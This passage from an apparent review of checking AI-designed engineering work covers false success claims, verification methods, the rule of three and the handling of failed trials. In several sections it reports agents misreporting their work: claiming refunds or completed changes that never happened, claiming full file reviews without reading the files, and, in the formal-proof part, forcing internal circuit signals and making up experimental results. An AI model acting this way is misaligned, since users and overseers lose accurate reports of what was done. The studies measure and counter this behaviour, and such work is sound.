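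Some of the 712 runs failed on smaller points. One agent delivered all 18 required files but used the wrong column name in a data file, so the checking script could not read a hole's diameter and stopped before checking the later geometry. This error would break an automated workflow, but it doesn't show that the part itself was wrong.

Gao and colleagues also tested the scripts, which accepted 96 reference solutions after repairs and 85 alternative solutions, and rejected 42 defective submissions. But those 42 were either empty or contained a report without the design files, so this test is weak evidence of how the scripts handle plausible mistakes.

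### False success outside engineering

Rodrigues and colleagues compare their results with those of Advani (2026). *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* studies agents that claim success when a database shows otherwise, which Advani calls false success. One set of data comes from simulated customer service, where an agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 failed, and Advani classed 616 of those failures (36%) as false successes.

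The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This fits the idea that independent checks discourage false claims, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain with such checks, had only 15 false successes, and also differed from the other domains in other ways.

Advani identified the claims by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed". A person who read 200 of the classified messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The search could not classify another 361 failures, so the true share could be higher than 36%.

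In the second set of data, coding agents handled tasks such as email and payments, then wrote "success" or "fail" to a database, so their verdicts could be counted without interpreting language. The agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a verdict. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani included only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished.

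In program code, a successful build can hide the same problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to replace text fields with a dropdown menu. The agent changed one form, and after the program built successfully, it reported that all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page still used text fields. Such overstatements of success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study, but this is not the share of all coding tasks that end in one.

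An agent can also misreport the work it did, whether or not its result is correct. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80% of those runs, its report claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The 80% figure measures the accuracy of the reports, not the quality of the results, because an agent can make such a claim and still find every planted defect.

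### Why these rates cannot be ranked

The studies divide false claims by different totals. The rate among all attempts depends on how often agents fail as well as how often they claim success after failing:

$$\Pr(\text{false claim}) = \Pr(\text{failure}) \times \Pr(\text{claim} \mid \text{failure})$$

Suppose an agent claims success on every task it solves and on half of those it fails. On 100 easy tasks with 10 failures, it makes 95 claims, 5 of them false. On 100 hard tasks with 80 failures, it makes 60 claims, 40 of them false. From the easy set to the hard set, false claims rise from 5% to 40% of all tasks and from 5% to 67% of claims, but stay at 50% of failures.

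The next table counts every claim of success on a failed attempt, including attempts where the agent built nothing valid. One of its sources is *CodeActionBench* (2026), a robot control study that recorded both successes and claims of success over 75 attempts for each set-up.

| Study | False claims among all attempts | Among failed attempts | Among claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues, single attempt | 55 of 156 (35%) | 55 of 56 (98%) | 55 of 153 (36%) |
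| Rodrigues and colleagues, measure, then claim | 5 of 156 (3%) | 5 of 35 (14%) | 5 of 126 (4%) |
| Gao and colleagues | 712 of 2,142 (33%) | 712 of 1,506 (47%) | not reported |
| Advani, customer service | 616 of 9,876 (6%) | 616 of 1,730 (36%) | not reported |
| Advani, coding agents | 1,425 of 3,510 (41%) | 1,425 of 2,921 (49%) | 1,425 of 2,014 (71%) |
| *CodeActionBench*, set-up named Astra | 3 of 75 (4%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 57 (5%) |

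For single attempts at mechanical parts, the silent-failure rate is 14%, but the share of false claims is 35%, 36% or 98%, depending on which total is used as the denominator. Advani's figure of 76% for coding agents falls to 49% if the 1,042 runs that stopped without a verdict are also counted as failures.

Wrong designs that an agent declares finished can also become a larger share of failures as a loop improves. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), an agent built 108 factory simulations, of which 93 were valid. The other 15 all ran but gave wrong answers. The loop accepts a simulation only after it builds and runs, so the agent has to repair crashes, and the failures that remain tend to be silent.

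Dividing by the same total wouldn't make the studies comparable, because they differ in tasks, models, strictness and time limits. Even within one study, the choice of total can reverse a ranking. In EngiWorld, 74% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs ended with a declaration of completion, compared with 40% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Gemini looks more careful by this measure, but it ran out of turns before making any claim far more often. If every run that scored above zero also ended in a claim, about 53% of Opus 5's claims were right, compared with 48% of Gemini's.

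## Which checks catch bad designs, and what do they miss?

Requiring agents to see a part's measurements before declaring it finished eliminated most of their false claims, but the measurements could reveal only faults that someone had chosen to measure. Other checks have similar limits. The table lists the checks in order of strength and cost.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
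|---|---|---|
| Syntax and rule checks | The design is well formed and breaks no rule in the script | Whether it works |
| Simulation | The modelled design behaved correctly in the cases that ran | Other cases, and anything the model omits |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the model allows | Properties that nobody stated, and errors in the model |
| Physical test | The tested object worked under the test conditions, as far as the instruments could tell | Other copies, other conditions and long-term wear |
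| Expert review | Qualified people had no unresolved objection to what they saw | Anything outside the documents or the scope of the review |

The order is only approximate. A proof about a small circuit can take seconds, while a detailed simulation of a processor can take days. Architecture 2.0 also warns that a more detailed test is no improvement if it uses the wrong workload or baseline. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that checking already takes up 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of chip development.

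### From clean code to a working processor

Every part of a design can pass the two checks that are easiest to run, and the design can still fail as a whole. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) had an agent build simple processors from a blueprint, a structured file that lists the components, their connections and shared settings such as data widths. For each component (module), the agent wrote the circuit code and a test program. A linter, which finds syntax and structural errors without running the design, checked the code first. A simulator then ran the module against its test. When either check failed, the agent proposed a fix and a human engineer approved or rejected it.

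The agent rarely had trouble with syntax, and its modules passed their own tests, but the assembled processors always failed. The module that decodes instructions and the module that executes them used different binary codes for the same instructions. Modules that load and store data used different data widths, and some signals lacked the logic to synchronise them with the clock. The instruction memory also had no program file, so the processor could not fetch anything, which hid the width mismatches until Mohammed supplied the file.

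Tests of single modules can't catch mismatches between modules. Suppose the decoder sends 3 for "add" and the execution module expects 5. If each test uses its own module's number, both modules pass. The agent wrote each module and its test, so one misunderstanding could easily end up in both.

Mohammed fixed the mismatched codes with a single shared table of instructions, from which the agent regenerated the modules and the tests. The whole processor also had to match a Python model that predicts the contents of its registers and memory after every instruction. The agent wrote this model too, so an error in the blueprint could still end up in both the processor and the model. Some of the mismatches can be found without a simulation, and Mohammed recommends that future agents compare widths and settings across modules before running one.

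Mohammed loaded one of the paper's two processors onto a field-programmable gate array. He synthesised the other into a circuit but did not load it onto a chip. The paper lists the types of error but not how often each occurred, so it can't be used to estimate how often modules that pass their tests individually fail when combined.

### How much a clean test record proves

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. It can, however, limit how common failures are. Suppose a design fails in a fraction $p$ of the situations it will meet in use. It then passes $n$ independent tests, drawn at random from those situations, with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

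$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a design passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a design that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure. The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean tests, and one in a million takes 3 million. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

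The tests have to be independent. If the 300 tests are ten load cases, each repeated 30 times on a simulator that always gives the same answer for the same load, they count as ten tests, and the limit is 26%. The tests also have to resemble the design's actual use. A bracket that has passed 300 tests with loads from above may still fail under a load from the side.

The rule of three also assumes that nobody used the tests to choose or change the design. Suppose a loop generates 1,000 candidates, each of which fails in 2% of situations, and runs all of them on the same 300 tests. Any one candidate passes every test with probability $0.98^{300}$, or 0.23%. If the candidates fail independently of one another, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes every test. The loop will pick a candidate that passed, and the rule will put its failure rate below 1% when it is actually 2%.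 The same selection effect inflates the winning score in a noisy search.

Repairing designs against the tests is worse, because the loop can fix the cases that failed and nothing else. In the extreme case, a program that stores the 300 correct answers will pass all 300 tests and fail on every other input.

So the final test has to use cases that the loop has never used. A design that fails 2% of the time has a 0.23% chance of passing 300 new cases, even if it passed earlier tests by luck. If it fails and the engineers feed the failed cases back into the loop, those cases become tuning data and the next design needs new ones.

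Engineers can reuse a held-back test a few times if they report only that a design failed, with no details, but the test must be longer. Suppose they want to limit the total risk of approving a design with a failure rate of 1% or more to 5% over ten attempts. Each attempt can then carry a risk of only 0.5%, which requires about 530 trials without a failure instead of 300.

### When the same checker gives the feedback and the grade

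Feeding test results back to the proposer is one of the most effective things a loop can do. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on beams, trusses and frames. Language-model agents choose a structure's dimensions and materials. A finite-element program, which divides the structure into small pieces, calculates the stresses and deflections. A script then compares the results with building-code limits. For example, a beam supported at both ends may sag by at most 1/250 of its span.

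If a design breaks a limit, the loop gives the model feedback on which limit was broken, by how much, and which way to change the design, such as making the section taller. It repeats this for up to ten rounds. A second stage can then generate three variants and keep the one with the highest quality score. Luo and colleagues ran each of 44 cases ten times with the feedback and ten times without it.

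| Structure | Cases | Runs that met the code, no feedback | Runs that met the code, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam supported at both ends | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The feedback multiplied the computing cost by two to three, but it was still only about 0.05 yuan per design. Without feedback, adding agents made no difference: a single prompt, one agent with all the tools and a team of five agents each reached 56.8%. On a subset of nine cases, removing the repair stage from the full system cut compliance from 100% to 71.1%. This is good evidence that the feedback caused the improvement.

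But the same checker supplied both the feedback and the final grade. The loop repairs a design until the checker finds no violations, and Luo and colleagues count a run as compliant if it ends with none. In effect, 98.6% is the share of runs that reached the loop's stopping condition.

This is less damaging than tuning a design on a random sample of tests. A limit on sag is a fixed requirement, so a beam that the loop adjusts until it passes does meet the limit, provided the calculation is right. But if the script checks a limit incorrectly or leaves it out, the loop can violate that limit in every design and still get a perfect grade.

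The finished designs also had smaller safety margins. They used 5.8% less material on average, and the mean of their lowest safety factors (how many times over a structure meets a requirement) fell from 10.4 to 6.7. That is still a wide margin on everything the script checks, but material that isn't needed to pass those checks may protect the structure against a load the script omits.

Luo and colleagues tested the finite-element program independently. On ten standard cases, its results were within 1 to 3% of those from textbook formulas or separate models in ANSYS, a commercial package. They report no comparable test of the code-checking script, and they leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. They describe eight of the 12 beams supported at both ends as undersized at the start, yet all 12 passed without repair. Four of the nine continuous beams failed, although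 they describe all nine as compliant at the start. These mismatches may only reflect loose labels, but an error in the script could also produce them, so testing it seems worthwhile.

The quality score rose from 63.8 to 71.4, but this is weaker evidence because the second stage selects designs using that score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and report the material and safety figures as a cross-check.

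The 440 runs with feedback are not 440 independent tests. The model ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its answers, so ten runs of one case are close to being one run. All 60 truss runs passed, which would put the failure rate below 5% if the runs were independent. But they covered six different trusses, and six passes show only that the rate is below 39%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the six trusses came from a regular grid of spans and panel counts, not a random sample of real projects.

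All six failed runs involved frames. The loop could change the size of a frame's members but not their layout, and some layouts could not meet the limits at any size it tried. The system marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations, so an engineer would know to redesign them.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case instead of a sample. An engineer states a property, such as "this circuit never gives two requesters access at once", and a program searches for a way to violate it. If the search finishes, it produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of inputs that violates the property. For large designs the search may never finish, because the number of possible states grows too quickly.

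Zheng and colleagues point out that a property must express the actual requirement and refer to the right signals at the right moments. The proof tool can reject a badly written property, but it can't detect that the engineer meant something else. A proof can also be vacuous. If a property has the form "whenever A happens, B follows" and A can never happen, the property is true regardless of B.

*DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) compared two agents on proving ten properties of an arbiter, a circuit that gives several requesters turns at a shared resource. Both agents could run a proof tool and revise their work, but the DUET agent could also run experiments, such as reproducing a counterexample in a simulator to see what had gone wrong. The ordinary agent proved three properties, plus a fourth whose proof turned out to be vacuous. The DUET agent proved six, including a meaningful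 version of that fourth property. These results are only a first indication, because the test involved one small circuit and one attempt per property, and the agents came from a company that sells such tools.

To reproduce a counterexample properly, the DUET agent had to drive the circuit's inputs until the failure appeared. Unless the instructions forbade it, the agent instead forced the circuit's internal signals to the failing values, which trivially reproduces any failure. Strict instructions helped, but the agent still sometimes forced the outputs in the evaluation. At worst, it made up experimental results. Smith and colleagues reduced this by requiring the agent to cite the experiment logs for each claim.

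None of this produced a false proof, because the proof tool, not the agent, decided whether a property held. The GPU kernels, by contrast, could interfere with their own evaluators. For the experiments too, a simulator interface that lets the agent set only the inputs would be safer than telling it not to change anything else.

A subtler problem is that the agent derived the ten properties from its own summary of what the circuit's code does. One property required the arbiter to grant access only to a requester that is asking for it in the same cycle. The proof tool found counterexamples, and the agent then revised the property and proved the new version. Smith and colleagues say the original property was wrong, so the revision was appropriate. But if the circuit had been faulty, the agent could have rewritten the property to fit the fault in the same way. Properties can establish that a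 circuit does what somebody needs only if they come from a specification written independently of the code.

Even a good specification can omit a whole category of requirement. Architecture 2.0 gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that became public in 2018. For two decades, designers had made processors faster by letting them run instructions before it was certain that a program needed them. Programs still computed the right results, so every functional test passed. But instructions run early left traces in memory that programs share. An attacker could use those traces to read another program's secrets, and the usual checks did not cover such leaks.

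### Physical test

A physical test includes whatever the simulator left out. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, shows that such tests are useful but that much can still go wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab tried to make compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Learned models proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product. In 17 days, the lab tried 353 recipes for 57 compounds.

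The experiments exposed errors in the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced the simpler LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations predict LaMnO₃ to be highly unstable, although chemists make it routinely. La₅Mn₅O₁₆ probably looked stable only because the calculations underestimated the stability of LaMnO₃.

A failed experiment doesn't prove that a compound can't be made. When the researchers reground some of the A-Lab's failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they produced two more of the target compounds. The A-Lab could not have found those recipes because its software had no option to grind a sample twice.

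The dispute over the A-Lab is about how it identified what it had made. The laboratory X-rayed each powder to get a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so it simulated them from the predicted structures. Learned models then estimated which compounds were in the sample, and an automated fitting program confirmed the result. If the target made up less than half of the sample, the loop tried another recipe. As in the structural study, the same check guided the search and determined which results were reported as successes.

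*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, as the paper was originally titled, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds that were disordered versions of the predicted ones. For example, two metals that occupy separate, fixed positions in an ordered crystal might share the same positions at random in a disordered one. The database used for the predictions contains only ordered structures, so a known disordered compound can look like a new ordered one.

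Gerbrand Ceder, a senior author of the A-Lab paper, had responded to an early version of this criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

Szymanski and colleagues later published an *Author Correction* (2026). They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36. The other four were inconclusive because their patterns were too similar to those of known compounds. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues also wrote that by new compounds they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science.

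The correction doesn't refute the critics, because the two groups largely asked different questions. The manual analysis tested whether a pattern could be explained without the target compound, and counted a partly disordered version as a success. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the compounds were new. A sample of a known, disordered material can pass the first test and fail the second. If the re-analysis is right, the automated identification was fairly good at telling whether the target was present in some form. But it could not support the claim of new materials, which had made the original paper remarkable.

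Even among the 36 confirmed samples, many were far from pure and contained prominent by-products. Resolving the four inconclusive samples would require a different kind of measurement, because analysing the same patterns more carefully won't help.

### Expert review

Experts can ask questions that nobody has written into a script. Architecture 2.0 suggests that an hour of review that finds a basic security flaw can be worth more than 100 processor-hours of simulation. It also cautions against replacing the experts with several AI reviewers. If the reviewers share a model or training data with the proposer, they may miss the same flaws, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the design is sound.

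The most ambitious recent claim of expert approval comes from Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*. Their system designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. It optimised the layout and dimensions and simulated the result under wind and wave loads. A design had to satisfy limits on tilt, strength, resonance and fatigue. It also had to score at least 85 out of 100 on an internal formula, with no part of the score below 60:

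$$S = 0.15\,s_{\text{capacity}} + 0.30\,s_{\text{steel}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{cost}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{constructability}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{fatigue}}$$

Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score. A design that scored 100 for capacity, steel and cost but only 60 for constructability and fatigue life would get 88 overall and pass. The formula therefore mostly measures how economical a design is, and safety depends mostly on the separate limits.

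Yu and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of existing projects that had passed regulatory review, so roughly nine in ten approved projects would have scored below it. The threshold is a demanding standard for quality, but it doesn't separate designs that regulators accept from those they reject.

To check the formula, the team scored 11 existing projects a second time using published classification rules. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, but the team had also used all 11 projects to calibrate the formula.

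The team then submitted its best design, which had scored 91, to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. The society's experts sent three rounds of questions, on the basic design and its stability, on strength and fatigue, and on the mooring and extreme weather. After the team answered with further analyses and revised the design, the society granted Approval in Principle, which confirms that the concept meets the relevant rules and is sound enough to proceed to detailed design.

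A single approval can't prove that the threshold is "genuinely predictive", although Yu and colleagues conclude that it does. They submitted no design that scored below 85, so nobody knows whether the society would have approved those too. By the exact form of the rule of three, one pass in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. And the experts approved a revised design, not the one on which the loop had stopped.

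The approval does not cover detailed design, fabrication, installation or final classification. In the simulations, the foundation needs 8.1% less steel per megawatt than TuQiang, a 20-megawatt floating turbine that more than 200 people spent two years developing. That comparison could change once engineers add the details. The system doesn't produce weld maps, inspection schedules or lifting plans. It also can't simulate breaking waves reliably, so the design would still need wave-tank tests and a full-scale prototype before anyone could claim that it survives a typhoon.

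## What is lost when failed trials are left out of the data?

Many loops store only the designs that passed their checks, even though a failed check is also a result. A surrogate model trained on those records can learn how well working designs score, but not how often designs work. This is selection bias, because a trial's outcome determines whether it enters the data.

Suppose an engineer runs two machine settings ten times each. Setting A works twice and scores 90 both times, while setting B works eight times and scores 80 each time. A model trained only on the successes will prefer A. But if each failure counts as zero, A averages 18 and B averages 64.

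For any setting $x$, let $p(x)$ be the chance that a trial works, $m(x)$ the average score of the trials that work, and $v$ the value of a failed trial. The average value of a trial is then

$$V(x) = p(x)\,m(x) + (1 - p(x))\,v$$

$m$ can be estimated from a log of successes, but $p$ cannot. If a failed trial is worth $v$, the two settings are equally good on average when 18 + 0.8$v$ = 64 + 0.2$v$, or $v$ ≈ 76.7. So A is better on average only if a failed trial is worth nearly as much as a successful one.

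The average is the right measure for a process that a factory will run every day. If the engineer needs just one good part and can throw the failures away, the number of attempts matters too. In ten attempts, A has an 89% chance of working at least once, so its best result averages 80.3 (counting ten failures in a row as zero). B will almost certainly give 80. A's average best result is higher than B's only with ten or more attempts. In both cases, the engineer needs the success rates to choose between A and B.

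Whole regions can disappear from the data in the same way. If every trial of a setting fails, the log has no entry for it, so it looks the same as a setting that nobody has tried. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that standard uncertainty estimates cannot identify predictions that are unreliable because of missing examples. Some surrogates become less certain far from their data, but they can't distinguish a gap left by failures from one that nobody has explored. A search method that favours uncertain designs may therefore select designs from a region where trials have already failed.

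### Why zero can mislead

Counting failures as zero corrected the ranking of A and B, but zero isn't always an accurate record of what happened. Take three disappointing trials on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | What the loop learns about the score | Error if it records 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator crashed | Nothing directly | Unknown, possibly large |
| The reading was below the instrument's detection limit of 5 | It is between 0 and 5 | At most 5 |
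| The design worked but scored 12 | It is 12 | 12 |

A crash can reflect the software as much as the design, as the mesh failures in the wing study showed, whereas a poor but valid score helps the surrogate find better designs. If three neighbouring settings score 12, 20 and 30, the trend suggests searching towards the third. Recording all three as failures with a value of zero erases that trend.

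Failed chemical reactions also vary in how informative they are. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, distinguish reactions that make an unexpected product from reactions that leave the ingredients largely unchanged. They consider the unexpected products especially useful for training because they show where a model's predictions stop being correct. When the intended product is missing, it is often unclear from published records whether nothing reacted or something else formed.

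### Four ways to record a failure

The simplest method is to give every failed trial the same bad score, but that score can easily be too harsh or too mild, as with the crashing compiler settings described earlier.

Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, tested how much the penalty recorded for a failed trial matters. They ran searches of 100 trials on two artificial functions with regions where every trial failed, repeating each search five times. On the first function, recording failures as 0 gave a faster start, but −1 gave a better final result. On the second, −1 worked well, while 0 made good settings hard to find.

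Their alternative is to record each failure as the worst successful result so far:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if trial } i \text{ worked} \\ \text{the lowest successful score so far} & \text{if trial } i \text{ failed} \end{cases}$$

This approach made rapid early progress on both functions without requiring anyone to choose a penalty value, but its final result on the first function was worse than with the −1 penalty.

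Wakabayashi and colleagues then used the method to grow thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide used for electrodes. The loop chose the flow of ruthenium, the temperature and the distance of an ozone nozzle. It scored each film by dividing its resistivity at room temperature by its resistivity at 4 kelvin, a ratio that is higher for purer films. One of the first five attempts didn't form the material, so the loop recorded it as 13.1, the worst score among the other four. The best of those four scored 33.4. Within 35 growth runs the loop reached 80.1, the highest value reported for strontium ruthenate films under this kind of strain. They didn't run a parallel laboratory search that recorded failures differently, so it's unclear how much this method of recording them contributed to the result.

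Recording each failure as the worst successful score so far can also rate failures too highly. If the loop has only the 20 trials of A and B, that score is 80. Recording A's eight failures as 80 gives A an average of 82, so A still beats B. The method ranks B above A only after some other design has worked and scored below 76.7.

Censored values avoid inventing a score by recording a limit. If a reading falls below the detection limit $L$, the loop records "less than $L$". When fitting the surrogate, it then favours predictions that make such a reading likely. If the surrogate predicts an average of $\mu(x)$ with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, that likelihood is

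$$\Pr(y < L) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{L - \mu(x)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $L$ is 5 and $\sigma$ is 2. A prediction of 3 gives a likelihood of 84% and a prediction of 1 gives 98%, so the record hardly distinguishes them. A prediction of 15 gives less than one in a million. The censored record therefore rules out high predictions without forcing low ones down to zero.

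The same method works for a program that the loop stops after 60 seconds, because its running time is at least 60 seconds. It doesn't work for a flow solver that stops after two hours, because the solver's running time puts no limit on the wing's lift-to-drag ratio. The method also distorts the surrogate if the low reading came from a broken detector.

The fourth method leaves failures out of the score model and uses them to train a separate feasibility model, like the one described earlier. It preserves both the scores of A and B (90 and 80) and their success rates (20% and 80%), so an engineer can make one choice for a daily process and another for a single part. But the score model still learns only from successes, so it may be badly wrong in regions where designs fail. If the feasibility model is also wrong there, nothing keeps the search out of those regions.

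| Record of a failure | Average for A | Average for B | When it distorts the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | Failure rates differ between designs |
| Fixed penalty of 0 | 18 | 64 | Good designs lie close to failures, or the penalty doesn't suit the scale |
| Worst result so far (80) | 82 | 80 | Every success so far is good, or good designs lie close to failures |
| Censored value | depends on the limit | depends on the limit | The failure puts no real limit on the score |
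| Separate feasibility model | 90, with a 20% chance of working | 80, with an 80% chance of working | The feasibility model is wrong |

### What the choice does to a search

*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on artificial functions, running each 100 times with 100 trials per run. The table gives the range across four functions with continuous settings. The ranks compare 11 methods by how far their best result was from the optimum over the whole search.

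| Treatment of failures | Share of trials that failed | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 63–94% | 6.6–9.7 |
| Record the worst result so far | 3–9% | 5.9–7.5 |
| Model feasibility separately and require at least an even chance | 9–50% | 4.1–5.0 |
| Random search, for comparison | 28–56% | 8.2–9.2 |

Ignoring failures led to more failed trials than choosing settings at random. When the loop ignores a failure, the surrogate gets no new data, so the same setting still ranks highest and the loop proposes it again. This re-proposal can use up the whole budget.

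Recording the worst result for failed trials prevented most failures but often kept the search away from the best settings too. Hickman and colleagues found that this effect was most noticeable when the optimum lay near a failing region, because the penalty spread to the optimum. With the separate feasibility model, more trials failed, but the search found good settings sooner.

That seems to conflict with Wakabayashi and colleagues' finding that adding a feasibility model could slow the search. But they also entered an artificial score for each failure in the score model, so those scores still distorted it, and the feasibility model made the search more cautious. Hickman and colleagues fitted the score model only to real measurements. The studies also used different functions and search rules, and five repeats are too few to measure small differences. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving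 Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, notes that a feasibility model can itself make a search too cautious when good conditions lie close to a failure boundary.

Ignoring failures does less damage when the loop chooses from a fixed list and can't repeat a choice. Hickman and colleagues tested this on 1,276 candidate solar-cell materials, of which only 111 were stable. A search that ignored failures had to try 8.9% of the list to find a suitable material, compared with 4.2% when it recorded each failure as the worst result so far. On a list of 270 possible drug molecules, where only about a quarter of random choices failed, ignoring failures worked better. It found the best molecule after trying 7.6% of the list, compared with 11.9% when failures were recorded that way. The drug result is weaker evidence than a laboratory test, because chemists had tried only 96 of the molecules and a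 model filled in the outcomes for the rest.

All these methods become less reliable when a setting works only some of the time, as with A and B. One failed trial of B could make it look hopeless, even though it works 80% of the time. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Observation Failures* reports that earlier methods for such cases have no theoretical guarantees and sometimes perform badly in practice. It proposes a new method and proves that its average shortfall from the best setting shrinks towards zero as the search continues.

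### Experiments with failed reactions

Chemistry has the clearest evidence on the value of failures as training data, partly because chemists leave so many of them unpublished. Alexander Norquist of Haverford College told the college that a paper reporting five compounds might draw on a hundred reactions. A reader would see five successes in five attempts when the real success rate was 5%.

In 2016, Raccuglia, Norquist and colleagues trained a model to predict which ingredients would form crystals. *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (Physics Today, 2016) reports that their data covered nearly 4,000 experiments, including failures they had copied from unpublished notes. According to ChemistryViews, 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists.

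This result compares a model trained on failures with chemists who had learned from years of their own. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of keeping failures in the data, although people often cite it as evidence for doing so. The model also differed from the chemists in its algorithm, its descriptions of the ingredients and the number of reactions it could draw on, and any of these could explain the 11-point gap. To measure the effect of the failures alone, the team would have had to train two models, one with the failures and one without, and test both in the laboratory.

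Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, deliberately degraded good datasets. According to *How clearer reporting of negative experimental results would improve reaction planning* (2022), they took data on four common types of reaction and trained models to predict yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction makes. They then added experimental error, restricted which reactions the data covered, or removed poor results.

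Removing poor results worsened the predictions most. Chemistry World reports that prediction error rose by more than 50% when the team removed many of the low-yield reactions, and by 30% when they kept only certain combinations of ingredients. Adding measurement error had the smallest effect. The team also invented failures by assigning a yield of 0% to random combinations of ingredients. This made the predictions more accurate, probably because most random combinations do fail. Strieth-Kalthoff saw the improvement as a sign of how important negative data is, not as a solution.

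Connor Coley, a chemist at MIT who was not part of the team, told Chemistry World that missing failures are not necessarily the main problem with published data. Reports also leave out details such as the order in which someone added the ingredients or whether they stirred the mixture.

*Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) deleted all failed reactions, defined as those with a yield of 20% or less, from the training data. The table gives the average prediction error for two sets of reactions, in percentage points of yield.

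| Training data | 3,955 similar reactions | 11,328 varied reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 11.1 | 27.9 |
| Successes plus inferred failures | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| All results | 4.0 | 7.1 |

A model trained only on yields above 20% will seldom predict a lower one, so it will usually overestimate the yield by at least 20 percentage points when a reaction produces nothing. This is probably why deleting the low yields did more harm in the varied set, where fewer than 29% of the reactions succeeded.

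But the successes-only models also had less data, with 37% of the labelled reactions in the first set and 22% in the second, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of leaving out failures. Boser and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller training set explains part of the gap. A fairer control would use an equally small sample that includes failures.

The middle row of the table shows how much a model can recover when failures are left out of the data. Boser and colleagues hid some known successes among reactions with unknown outcomes, then trained a classifier to separate the remaining known successes from that mixture. They used the hidden successes' scores to estimate how low a real success was likely to score, and added reactions below that level to the training data as failures. In the first set, 91% of the inferred failures were real, and they included 66% of all the failures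 in the mixture.

The method assumes that the reported successes are a random sample of all successes. This is doubtful for published reactions, because chemists favour familiar ingredients, and for design loops, because a search concentrates its trials where predicted scores are good. Even in these favourable tests, the inferred failures were less useful than real ones.

Toniato and colleagues at IBM trained a language model on reactions from US patents to predict the product of a reaction, then adapted it to a narrow class of reactions in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, which used only successful reactions. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a second model learned to tell successes from failures and rewarded the language model for predictions that looked like successes.

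| Data for the new class | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes, 748 failures | 54.9% correct | 58.6% correct |
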